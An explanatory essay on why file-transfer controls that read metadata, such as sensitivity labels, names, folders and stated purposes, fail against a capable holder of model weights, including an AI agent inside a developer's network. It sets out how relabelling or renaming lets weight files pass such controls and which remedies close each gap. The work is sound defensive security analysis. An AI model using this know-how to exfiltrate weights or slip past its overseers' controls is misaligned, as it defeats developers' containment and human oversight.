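# Why metadata-based controls on model weight transfer fail against capable agents

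## Model weights, their metadata and the controls on moving them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Developers store them as large files, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. Most companies with the strongest models keep their weights private, so they need ways to stop the files from leaving their networks.

A transfer control is a mechanism that permits, blocks or flags the movement of a file across a boundary, such as the edge of a company network. Many of these controls rely on metadata, which is information about a file rather than its contents, such as its name, type, author, timestamps, folder of origin or a sensitivity label like "confidential". Metadata-based controls work well against accidents, because an employee who attaches the wrong file to an email has usually not changed its label. But a person who wants to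 get the file out, and has permission to rename and relabel it, can change the metadata that the control checks. AI agents, which are programs that can write code and carry out long tasks on their own, may be able to do the same once a company gives them access to its files.

### What a weight file contains

A language model consists mostly of tensors, which are large grids of numbers. Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts many openly published models, maintains safetensors, a widely used file format for storing them. Under the specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header, which follows as readable text. The header lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor, and can include free-text notes. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The software caps the header at 100 megabytes, so this metadata is only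 a small fraction of a file of many gigabytes.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is a convenient example because anyone can look at its files. One full copy on Hugging Face takes up 1.56 terabytes in 118 files. The weights are split into 96 numbered files, most of them about 17 gigabytes. The second is named "model-00002-of-000096.safetensors". The copy also includes some small files, such as a licence and a 7-kilobyte configuration file. A private developer's copy of its own model could look much the same.

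A model's size depends on how many parameters, or individual weights, it has and how precisely the developer stores each one. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, which is most of the model's total size. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, Willison (2025) measured the earlier Kimi K2 at 958.52 gigabytes for 1 trillion parameters, or about one byte each. K3 therefore has 2.8 times as many parameters but takes up roughly 1.6 times the space. The French developer Mistral released the weights of another model with 1 trillion parameters in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

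Public data on the size of closed models is much poorer. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) assumed that frontier models, the most capable of their time, reach terabytes, based on an outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. RAND considered this size an advantage for defenders because it makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is so much smaller that an engineer can memorise it and leave with it.

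### Why a copy is worth as much as the original

A copied weight file runs exactly as the original does, so whoever takes it avoids the cost of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. According to RAND, a thief needs only the architecture, which they might infer from the structure of the weights, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

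A company that serves a model over the internet can monitor how customers use it and cut them off, but it can do neither when a thief runs a stolen copy on other machines. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of openly published ones, potentially without any of the mitigations.

The owner also cannot call a copy back. RAND knew of one, and possibly two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the strongest at the time, citing reports on models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both counts can be right if these leaks are not classed as thefts, since both developers had given copies to outsiders before the weights spread. The absence of confirmed thefts is also less reassuring than it looks, because many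 of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

RAND separately lists attacks that copy a model through its answers. The attacker sends the model many questions and uses the replies to reproduce it. Controls on file transfer do little to stop this because no weight file moves.

### Four things a control can read

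Suppose Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 private and an employee tried to send the second weight file to an outside address. A transfer control could check the file's metadata, its content, the size and destination of the transfer, or the state of the machines involved.

The metadata is the easiest part to check because a control can examine it without reading most of the 17 gigabytes. The metadata outside the file includes a name ending in ".safetensors", the folder the file came from, the account that owns it and any sensitivity label. Inside the file, the header gives the names and shapes of the tensors. However, the employee can change any attribute that ordinary write access covers without changing the model's weights.

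A content-based control examines the numbers in the file. It might compute a fingerprint, a value derived from the content that identifies the file or its close copies, and compare it with the fingerprints of a list of protected files. It might instead test whether the data statistically resemble weights. Renaming the file does not affect either method. However, the control must process far more data than a metadata-based one and needs access to it in unencrypted form.

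Volume and destination are properties of the transfer, so renaming the files does not change them. One piece of Kimi K3 is 17 gigabytes, and the whole model is 1.56 terabytes. A control at the network's edge can count the bytes and record where they are going without inspecting their contents. However, a byte count cannot distinguish 17 gigabytes of weights from 17 gigabytes of video, so a limit on outbound data also restricts legitimate work. RAND's experts disagreed sharply on the merits of such a limit.

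Before a transfer begins, a storage server can refuse to release the file, or the key that decrypts it, unless the requesting computer runs approved software. RAND's benchmarks include frequent comparison of security software against a protected reference copy, and some chips can sign a statement of what their machine is running, which is called attestation. If the 17-gigabyte file leaves such a system still encrypted and the key stays behind, the recipient cannot use it.

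### How data loss prevention works

Data loss prevention (DLP) software is the common commercial tool for controlling file movements. An administrator writes rules, each pairing a condition with an action. The condition might be a file type, a label, a pattern in the text or an outside recipient. When a movement meets the condition, the software logs it, warns the user, holds it for review or blocks it.

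Companies install DLP in three main places. One is the laptop, where a background program monitors the user copying files to a USB drive, uploading them through a browser or printing them. The program can read a file before it is encrypted for transfer, and can record which user and application made the attempt. It covers only machines where the company has installed it.

DLP software running at a network gateway, the point through which outgoing email and web traffic passes, can cover many machines at once. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the software can inspect a file in it only if the company decrypts the traffic at the gateway. Otherwise, it can check only the destination and the amount of data.

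In cloud storage, DLP usually works through the storage provider's interfaces. It scans files in place and checks who can open them, so it can act when somebody shares a folder with an outside account, even if no file has passed through the company's network.

For the Kimi K3 file, a laptop rule might block copying any ".safetensors" file to removable storage. A gateway rule might hold any upload over a certain size to an unfamiliar address, and a cloud rule might forbid sharing anything labeled "confidential" outside the company. The first and third rules depend on metadata. DLP can also read content, but vendors developed much of that ability for text such as payment card numbers, health records and passages from registered documents. A weight file has almost no text beyond its header. Unless the company adds a detector made for weights, its DLP rules will tend to rely on names, types and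 labels.

How much this matters depends on where the weights are. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, and expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends secure servers over local devices. RAND went further in its 2024 report, writing that nobody may copy weights in a way that makes them "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". DLP is designed to control transfers of that sort of file, and it may be the last safeguard left once someone has made such a copy of the weights.

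### The holder and the capable agent

The holder is whoever can read and write the file. That may be an employee (such as the Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets), an intruder using an employee's account, or an AI agent working for the company. Their motives are very different, but a control that registers only an authorised account and a file cannot easily distinguish between them. According to RAND, measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders.

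A capable agent is a person or AI system that holds the weights and can run code, learn how a control behaves and adapt to it. The term excludes employees who transfer a file by accident, since most label-based rules work well against such mistakes. A capable agent can alter the file and its attributes, but does not necessarily control the DLP software, the network equipment or the chips in the server.

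One response is to deny even authorised staff direct read access to the weights, as RAND's benchmark for defence against insiders does. Staff instead work through restricted interfaces that make copying hard. RAND conceded that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying models' inner workings, give full access and so do not meet the benchmark. The benchmark allows up to 100 people output-limited access and up to 50 direct access on an isolated network, and lets only 20 make copies. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless a company cut access sharply, for instance to the low tens of people, but others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

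### RAND's security levels

These benchmarks belong to a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the attacker definitions, which set rough upper limits on the people, time and money used in each class of operation.

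| Level | Attacker the level should stop | Approximate ceiling on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access |
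| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The top such institutions, in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

RAND's security levels address insider threats only from SL3 upward. RAND states that SL2 excludes them, and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Each higher level relies less on the good behaviour of people with access. At SL1, the company trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company devices. SL3 removes direct read access to the weights. At SL4, RAND no longer accepts software assurances alone at critical points and calls for hardware enforcement, including limits on how fast data can leave.

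An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into the table. RAND put two kinds of attacker in SL3, skilled outside professionals with no prior access and insiders with access but much less skill, because defending against them takes comparable investment. A capable AI agent inside a developer's network could have both the skill and the access. SL3 is the lowest level that covers attackers who already have access, but it may still underrate such an agent.

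RAND did not present the levels as a formal standard, and its experts agreed much less about the upper ones. Opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first-named author, has since called for a national programme to reach it.

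The scale is nonetheless widely used. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept it for weights, renaming the levels WSL1 to WSL5, and built a parallel scale for research ideas, which are harder to contain because they also exist in conversations and people's heads. Engineers also use the levels as design targets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme to move a system from SL3 towards SL4 by increasing the time a covert theft would take from minutes or hours to days or years.

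AI companies' security commitments vary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, the SL3 attackers, while others have made no public security commitment. Google DeepMind sets a security level for each dangerous capability. In the passages of its framework that appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company recommends level 4 for models that could automate machine learning research, provided that the whole field adopts it. It recommends level 2 for models that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and argues that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Under RAND's definitions, a company could fully meet the level 2 recommendation without any defence designed to stop its own staff.

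## Safeguards that rely on attributes the holder can change

A company with no defences designed against its own staff may still run several transfer controls that read metadata. Security standards accept this approach, with conditions. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says metadata allows "simpler and more effective flow control". For example, a system might let a file labelled Secret move to a Secret network but block one labelled Top Secret. NIST also tells organisations to consider whether the metadata describes the data accurately, whether it is protected from unauthorised changes, and how firmly the system binds it to the data.

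Protection against unauthorised changes does little to stop a holder who is authorised to make them. Under discretionary access control, as NIST defines it, a policy can let anyone with access to a file share its contents, change its security attributes and choose the attributes of new files. Most office computers work roughly this way, although some operating systems also support stricter labels that only an administrator can change.

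Eight common kinds of attribute compare as follows.

| Attribute | Where it sits | Who can write it | After copying or conversion | Purpose of the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity label | Metadata of the file or email | Users who can edit the file; labelling software | Ordinary copies keep it; a converted file may not | Stop staff from sharing confidential files by mistake |
| File name and extension | The file system, outside the contents | Anyone who can rename the file | Copies usually keep it; conversion usually changes the extension | Catch file types or project names that should stay inside |
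| Detected file type | The structure of the contents | Anyone who can rewrite the file | Copies keep it; conversion changes it | Catch files with the wrong extension |
| Author or other property | The document, or the file service's own database | Document editors, or the service | Varies; a new file may have a new author | Keep certain documents inside a team or company |
| Source folder | The file's current path | Anyone who can move or copy the file | A copy has the path of its new folder | Guard known stores of sensitive files |
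| Mark of the Web | A separate stream beside the file's data | Downloading programs; users can remove it | Disappears on file systems without such streams | Protect users from untrusted downloads |
| Lineage tag | The file, the machine or a server, depending on the product | DLP software | Tracked copies keep it; conversion depends on the product | Follow sensitive data as staff reuse it |
| Stated purpose | A request or log, usually on a server | The person or program making the request | Does not travel with the file | Make users think twice and give reviewers something to check |

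The holder can write or influence all eight, though to very different degrees.

### Sensitivity labels

Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for classifying and protecting company data, is a well-documented example. Each organisation defines its own labels, such as Public, General and Confidential, and staff or software attach one to a document or email. Microsoft's *Learn about sensitivity labels* describes a label as persistent because it sits in the file's metadata and stays there wherever someone saves the file. The label is also in clear text, so other companies' software can read and act on it.

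According to Microsoft's developer documentation, the software stores a label as a short list of names and values. One name contains the label's unique identifier and has the value "true". Other entries record the organisation, the time of labelling, and whether a person chose the label or software applied it. DLP products typically check that the entry with the identifier exists.

A persistent label survives copying, but users can still change it. By default, a user who removes a label or chooses a less sensitive one must give a justification before continuing. Administrators can read the justification later in a log called activity explorer. This is reasonable in an ordinary office, where a document's author often knows better than the software whether it is still confidential. But even honest users make mistakes fairly often, and Microsoft warns that default and mandatory labels can lead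 to inaccurate labelling if staff have no training.

A label can also apply encryption and restrict what particular people may do with a document. The protection then comes mainly from control of the key, and the label only selects the settings.

Sensitivity labels suit weight files less well than office documents. Microsoft's page lists Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook as the desktop programs that support them. The safetensors format has no field reserved for a label. A company could put one in the header's free-text metadata, but whoever holds the file could edit it.

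### What Purview's rules can test

Purview's DLP rules can use a label alongside many other conditions. According to Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, a rule for laptops can check whether a file has a particular label or none, whether its name contains certain words, its extension, type and size, whether it has a password, and whether the software failed to scan it. In SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file services, a rule can check who created a document. Email rules add the sender, recipient and subject line, among others. Rules in every location can also check for sensitive content, such as credit card numbers.

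When a laptop rule matches, it can log the action, block it, or block it unless the user overrides the decision. Microsoft's *Learn about Endpoint data loss prevention* gives the aim as helping to prevent "unintentional sharing", and the conditions suit that aim well.

The best signals for the second Kimi K3 file are its size and the software's failure to scan it, because neither depends on what the file is called.

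### File names and types

NIST states that systems transferring data between networks with different security policies should check that the contents follow the specification of an allowed format, and should not identify a data type by file name alone.

Some DLP products already do part of this. Trend Micro's *Content-aware Mechanisms*, which documents an older product, describes detecting a file's correct type even after someone changes the extension. Palo Alto Networks' *Endpoint DLP* also validates true file types. Purview can track Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files through any change of extension, but it only partially covers such changes for some text and source code files.

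Detecting a file's true type fixes a wrong extension, but it doesn't identify which files are secret. A safetensors file is easy to recognise from its header, but openly published models use the same format, and a company's researchers may have good reasons to move them. Blocking every safetensors file would interrupt that work, and blocking only files with certain names would mean relying on names again. Whoever writes the file also chooses its format, since software can store the same weights in more than one.

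### Files that Purview cannot scan

On laptops, Purview treats a file as unscannable if it is password-protected, causes certain text extraction errors, or exceeds a size limit. Microsoft gives the limit as 64 megabytes for uncompressed files and 256 megabytes for compressed ones. The 17-gigabyte Kimi K3 file is about 265 times the lower limit.

The format is another obstacle, because Microsoft's guide to DLP on laptops lists Office documents, PDFs, archives, text, web pages and source code among the monitored types, but no format made for model weights. Purview could probably read the small configuration file that comes with a model, since the list includes ".json" and ".config". Microsoft (2024) has since announced an increase from about 40 file types to more than 100 on Windows. Even if these include weight formats, the documented size limit would rule out a file this large.

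The administrator's rules determine what happens to an unscannable file. For supported file types, Microsoft's *Help protect files that Endpoint Data Loss Prevention fails to scan* describes a rule that can log the transfer, block it, or block it but let the user override the block. The guide's sample policy gives the reason: "There might be sensitive information in those files, but we don't know."

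For file types that Purview cannot read, an administrator can list extensions, and Purview then applies the rule to files with those extensions without scanning their contents (Microsoft, *Help protect against sharing of a defined set of unsupported files*). The control for exactly these formats therefore depends on an extension the holder can change. A broader option, "blanket protection" for unscannable files, has existed since March 2025, when Microsoft's *Endpoint Data Loss Protection (DLP)* (2025) announced it, but an administrator has to turn it on.

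Microsoft separated scannable and unscannable file types more sharply in 2026. *Endpoint Data Loss Prevention now supports a pre‑curated file extension list* describes a change that requires administrators to choose from types that Purview supports and can scan, instead of typing any extension into the ordinary extension condition. Older policies keep working, but an administrator who edits one must remove any unsupported extensions before saving it. Microsoft (2026) later moved the rollout from July to the second half of September. Unless the new list includes ".safetensors", a company writing a rule for that extension now has to use the separate feature for unsupported files.

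Email has a similar gap. itelio's *Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention default protection controls for Exchange Online*, a repost of a Microsoft notice, describes new protection for when classification fails because of a timeout or another error. The feature is off by default. Companies that turn it on may see more alerts because it reveals previously undetected failures.

Purview also has a more cautious setting, just-in-time protection, which blocks transfers of monitored files that the software has not yet evaluated. The administrator decides what happens if the evaluation never finishes. This is a limited form of default deny, which means blocking everything that has not been explicitly approved. It is limited because it covers only monitored files and blocks only the kinds of transfer for which the company already has a blocking rule.

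### Authors, properties and source folders

Documents can carry properties besides a sensitivity label, such as a department or project code. Microsoft's *Create a DLP policy to protect documents with FCI or other properties* explains that a policy "simply looks for a specific property name/value pair". In the guide's example, a Windows file server checks documents for personal data and records the result as a property, with a value such as High or Low. Microsoft 365 can then block the documents marked High. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention for endpoints* brought the same kind of rule to Windows laptops.

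The file server in this example classifies documents by examining their contents, so the original classification is fairly reliable. But the transfer control's rule checks only the property, which may no longer be correct if someone has since edited the document or its properties.

Rules based on a document's creator can fail even when the creator is recorded correctly. A file service can identify the creator from the signed-in account, which is harder to falsify than an author's name typed into a document. But the account that created a copy may have no connection to the source of its contents. Weight files also rarely have an author in the usual sense, because a training program writes them, possibly under an account that a whole team shares.

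Folder rules depend on where a file is now. Purview lets administrators exclude chosen folders on a laptop from inspection, according to Microsoft's answers to customers' questions, so it can treat two identical files differently. When a file is copied to a new folder, the copy's path doesn't show where the original was. Folder rules are more useful when the original folder is hard to copy from, as it would be under RAND's benchmark for defence against insiders.

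### Mark of the Web

Windows records a file's origin in a tag called the Mark of the Web. This is a well-documented example of how an origin tag behaves in everyday use, although it applies to incoming files and does not control outgoing weights.

*Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) explains that browsers add the mark to files they download, and that Outlook, Microsoft's email program, adds it to attachments that users save. Other programs then take extra precautions with marked files. Word, for example, opens marked documents in a restricted mode. In 2022, Microsoft started blocking macros (small programs inside documents) in marked files by default.

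The mark is stored in an alternate data stream, which is data that belongs to the file but is separate from its main contents. Microsoft's specification shows two lines of text, the second of which gives a number for the zone the file came from. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists 3 as the internet and 1 as the local network.

This design limits the mark, which Eric Lawrence's blog text/plain (2016) calls "valuable, but fragile". Downloading programs have to add it, and not all of them do. The storage must also support alternate data streams, which Microsoft's *Alternate Data Streams* describes as optional for a file system. The FAT32 format found on some USB drives does not support them, so a file copied to such a drive loses the mark. Users can also remove the mark from files they trust.

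This fragility matters less for downloads than it would for weights. The mark protects the user who holds the file, and that user normally wants the warning. A similar tag saying "from the weight store" would work only if the person stealing the weights left it in place.

### Lineage tags

Lineage tags are meant to solve the main problem with folder rules by following data after it leaves its original location. The security company Trellix offers data loss prevention (DLP) software that can add signatures to data based on the application or location it came from. These signatures "remain with sensitive content when it is copied or moved". Trellix calls this content fingerprinting, although the data's origin, as well as its content, can determine what gets a signature.

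The obvious use for an AI company would be to tag everything that leaves the weight store. A copy on another machine would then still be linked to its source, even if renamed. This improves on a folder rule, and the holder may not be able to edit the tag directly if the DLP software keeps it somewhere protected.

Data loss prevention software has to decide which new files should inherit a tag. A direct copy of a tagged file clearly should, but when a program reads one file and writes another, the software has to observe both operations and work out whether the output contains sensitive data. AI developers run such programs constantly. One might read the weights and produce a converted copy of the model, while another reads the same weights and produces a page of test scores. If the software tags both outputs, staff soon get false alarms about harmless files, but if it tags neither, it loses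 track of the converted model.

### Stated purposes in transfer requests

Some controls let a transfer go ahead if the user gives a reason or accepts responsibility. Purview, for example, can require users to justify lowering a label, and can let them override a block. An email rule can hold a message until the sender's manager approves it.

The stated purpose of a transfer is what the requester wants the company to believe. It is probably true most of the time, but software cannot check "sending to our testing partner" against the contents of a file. Asking for a purpose still has some value because it makes a careless user stop, and a false explanation may be useful evidence later.

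Approval by another person is stronger if that person checks something beyond the request. A manager could call the testing partner or look up whether a contract exists. NIST recommends human review where software cannot make the whole decision. It also describes audited overrides, which are recorded and let people in defined roles bypass a control in defined circumstances. Its example circumstances, a threat to human life and an event that endangers critical work, are far narrower than the everyday business reasons a DLP override may accept.

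### Records kept apart from the file

Some information about a file is stored on a server that the holder cannot write to. Purview's logs are an example. When a user copies a file to a USB drive, the log can include the user's name, the application, the file's size and path, its current and previous names, the drive's serial number, and a hash, which is a short value computed from the file's exact contents. Purview can also log the renaming of a file on a laptop, though it cannot block it. Later changes to the file do not erase these entries.

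Label changes leave a similar record. Earlier versions of Microsoft's labelling toolkit gave each change an identifier, and the audit log kept both the old and new identifiers so that an investigator could connect them. An investigator who found a file labelled Public could therefore discover that it was labelled Confidential the day before, if the log covered the change.

A log entry helps stop a transfer only if a control checks it before releasing the file. Purview's DLP rules can make a similar check on a user's insider risk level, which another part of Purview assigns from signs of risky behaviour. The user cannot edit this level as they could a file name, but it depends on the system having detected something suspicious.

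A record kept on a server can still be wrong. The file-sharing service Egnyte reads Purview labels and copies them into its own metadata when users upload, create or edit files, so if a file arrives with the wrong label, the server stores the wrong label too. Similarly, an audit log protects a user's justification from later changes, but the justification may have been false when the user entered it.

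The most dependable record of model weights would come from the storage system at the moment the training program writes the file, before any employee or AI agent can alter it. The system could record the file's location, size and hash, then log every account that reads it. A signed manifest, a digitally signed list of files and hashes, would let other machines check the same information. But a transfer control can use such a record only if it can match the record to the file someone is trying to send, and an ordinary hash stops matching if even one byte changes.

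## Why a control fails when its subject writes the evidence

Labels, file names, folder rules and stated purposes have different weak points, but they fail against a determined holder for the same reason. The argument has five premises:

1. The control decides from the file's attributes alone.
2. The holder can change those attributes, or make a copy that lacks them.
3. The changed copy is worth as much as the original.
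4. The holder can learn which attributes the control permits.
5. The holder can give the file at least one permitted set of attributes.

If all five are true, the holder can send the weights out and the control will approve the transfer, even if the software works as designed. A control that reads only attributes has to treat files with the same attributes alike. If it lets researchers send out test data labelled Public, it will also release the second Kimi K3 file once that file has matching attributes, and the administrator cannot block that file without also blocking the test data.

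Let P be the set of attribute combinations that the control permits, and R the set that the holder can give to a working copy of the weights. The control is certain to stop the holder only if P and R share no members. R is large because of premises 2 and 3, and at least one of its members is in P because of premise 5. The holder can find that member without relying on luck because of premise 4.

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), published on 1 April, is a joke about the same mistake. It defines an "evil" bit for packets, the small units in which the internet carries data. The sender sets the bit to 1 if the packet is part of an attack and to 0 if it is harmless. A network that dropped every packet marked 1 would block only the attacks that senders had labelled as attacks. Sensitivity labels are far more sensible, since most staff want their labels to be right, but someone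 who has decided to take a file has no more reason to label it honestly than an attacker has to set the evil bit.

### Which premise each remedy removes

The argument needs all five premises, so a company can defeat it by removing any one of them completely.

| Premise | Remedy | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The control decides from attributes alone | Read the contents, or limit outgoing bytes | Contents that are hard to disguise, or a limit low enough to matter |
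| 2. The holder can change or drop the attributes | Keep labels where the holder cannot write them, and make copies inherit them | An operating system or server outside the holder's control |
| 3. The copy keeps its value | Encrypt the weights and keep the key elsewhere | The holder never obtaining the key or an unencrypted copy |
| 4. The holder can learn what passes | Keep the rules secret | Blocked and permitted transfers revealing little |
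| 5. A permitted set is within reach | Require an approval that the holder cannot produce | Approvers who check more than the request |

Controls often remove only part of the subject's ability to write the evidence, and this is easy to mistake for full removal. For example, a digital signature can show that someone has altered a label, but it does not help if the control also accepts unsigned files. Taking away direct access to the weights, as RAND's benchmark for insiders does, instead reduces the number of people to whom the argument applies.

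### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. It usually cleared everyone on a machine for the most secret data it held and defended the machine against outsiders. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's view of a threat that this practice did not address, a malicious user who, much like a capable agent, has legitimate access and can write programs.

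Commercial computers of the time offered little protection. According to Anderson, their designers assumed that apparent violations would be accidental, so the controls were "there to contain accidents or errors". Microsoft states a similar aim for data loss prevention (DLP) on laptops.

The panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of authorised kinds of access. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file. A cell might permit reading but not writing. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

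- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

The second requirement makes it awkward to exempt programs from the checks. Anderson wrote that exempt programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Anderson applied the requirements to the HIS 635 mainframe and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while it was doing work for a user. The operating system itself was far too big to serve as the monitor, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

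DLP software on a laptop probably falls short too, because it does not cover every machine and is unlikely to be small enough to verify. But even a DLP program that met all three requirements could release the Kimi K3 file if it accepted the holder's label as true. In Anderson's design, an "external authority" decides what each user may do, and the program requesting access normally cannot reach the records of those rights. Both the evidence and the software that reads it therefore need protection from tampering.

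### Labels enforced by the operating system

Some operating systems give labels this protection. The kernel, the core of the operating system through which programs open files, stores the label and prevents ordinary users from changing it. A researcher can then have permission to edit a file's contents but not its label. This is the hardest case for the argument because it directly challenges the second premise.

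Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave the mathematics for such a system. They call a running program a subject, S, and a file or other resource an object, O. Every subject has a clearance, f₁(S), and a set of need-to-know categories, f₃(S), such as the projects it may work on. Every object has a classification, f₂(O), and its own categories, f₄(O). The subject may have access only if

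f₁(S) ≥ f₂(O) and f₃(S) ⊇ f₄(O).

The program's clearance must be at least as high as the file's classification, and the program must have every category attached to the file. Bell and LaPadula then proved that a system stays secure if it starts secure, no step changes any clearance or label, and every new access meets this condition. At each step, old accesses remain acceptable because the clearances and labels have not changed, and the system has checked the new ones. They added that the theorem applies only if the system guarantees that nobody can get around the rule.

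A program can evade a fixed label on the original file by copying the contents into an unlabelled one. *Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter on such systems, explains that the Bell-LaPadula model also forbids a program from writing data to a lower level. In practice, a program picks up the labels of all the files it reads, and every file it writes gets those labels by default. Renaming, copying or converting the weights then leaves the label in place. If the kernel works correctly and supplies the label to the control at the boundary, the second premise is false and the argument fails.

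But somebody usually needs to change a label. In a second version of the theorem, Bell and LaPadula let clearances rise and classifications fall, and proved that the system still counts as secure. Lowering a file's classification can never break the condition, because the condition compares only the current labels and does not test whether the contents deserve the new one.

*Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) gives an extreme example of this, an imaginary computer called System Z. When a user requests access to anything, System Z lowers every user and file to the lowest security level and grants the request. Everyone can then read everything, yet every state of the system meets the model's definition of security.

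According to *Multilevel Security*, Bell thought System Z was illegitimate because changing labels was not a valid operation in the model, but McLean answered that the model had never ruled it out. The usual fix is to add a rule called tranquility. Its strong form forbids any label change while the system is running, and its weak form forbids only changes that violate a stated policy. McLean considered a model with no exceptions "too confining to be practical".

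Strict inheritance avoids the guesswork of lineage tags by treating every output as sensitive, but AI developers would soon need exceptions. Even a page of test scores would carry the same label as the weights, so researchers could not send it to anyone outside. The textbook warns that, without careful design, everything can end up in the highest compartment, and that most application software needs changes before it can run on such a system.

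The exceptions are for trusted subjects, the people or programs allowed to break the rule against writing down. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974), a later volume of the same study, permits this only for subjects shown not to leak. It also keeps a file's access rights in the directory above the file, so that permission to write the file does not by itself give control over who can access it. A company restores the second premise if it makes the researchers who hold the weights trusted subjects or gives them administrator rights.

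The kernel's protection also covers only its own machine. Anderson noted that networked computers accepted each other's messages on the "questionable basis" that the other computer was secure. Even if one machine strictly enforces a label, the label is ordinary editable metadata on any machine that doesn't enforce it.

### The confinement problem

Even a label that nobody can change must still let programs use the data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The customer can complain about wrong results if the program does its job badly, but will generally see no sign if it leaks the data.

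Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels include files that one program writes and another reads. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to have, such as the bill for its services, which could carry information in the amount charged. Covert channels were never meant for communication, like a program's effect on the speed of the machine. Labels do little about covert channels because, as *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, a note on the Multics operating system, explains, these channels depend on pieces of information inside the system that have no access label.

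Total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program, is one sufficient rule, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". His alternative was to confine every program it calls, except those the customer trusts, and to let the customer determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. Enforcing this could take a lot of resources, so he also suggested a less demanding option for customers who can accept some leakage: limiting how much information the covert channels can carry.

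That compromise is more attractive for model weights than for a password because weights are so large. At 1,000 bits per second, sending the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take almost 400 years. Legitimate channels are probably the more serious risk for a whole model, because a company wants its researchers to send out datasets, results and openly published models, and some of those files are very large. This makes the fifth premise hard to remove. The argument would not apply to a company that permitted no large transfers, but few research groups could work there.

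### Rules that the holder does not know

A company can disclose that it uses DLP but keep its own rules secret. The holder then knows that some combinations of attributes pass but not which ones. This weakens the fourth premise and can work well against someone who has only one chance, especially if the first blocked transfer alerts a person who investigates.

The secret is hard to keep from staff, though. A holder who sends ordinary files as part of the job sees which ones go through, without doing anything suspicious. Warnings reveal more, because if the software tells users which rule they triggered so that they can correct an honest mistake, dishonest users learn the rule too. The company can show vaguer messages, but then careful employees will waste time working out what they did wrong.

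Secrecy can also lead people to trust a rule too readily because they have seen nobody get past it. Anderson was sceptical of a similar inference from "tiger teams", groups hired to break into computers. No known team had failed by 1972, but even a failure would not have shown that the system was secure.

### Relabelling that leaves a record

Relabelling often leaves traces that the holder may be unable to erase, such as entries in Purview's log. These traces can help stop a transfer only if a person or program checks them in time.

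A control could check the log first and, if someone has lowered a file's label in the past month, hold the file until a second person approves the transfer. The holder cannot rewrite the log, so the second premise no longer applies to files with such an entry. This improves on reading the current label alone. But, as with lineage tags, the history has to follow the data into new files, or a converted copy will show no record of relabelling.

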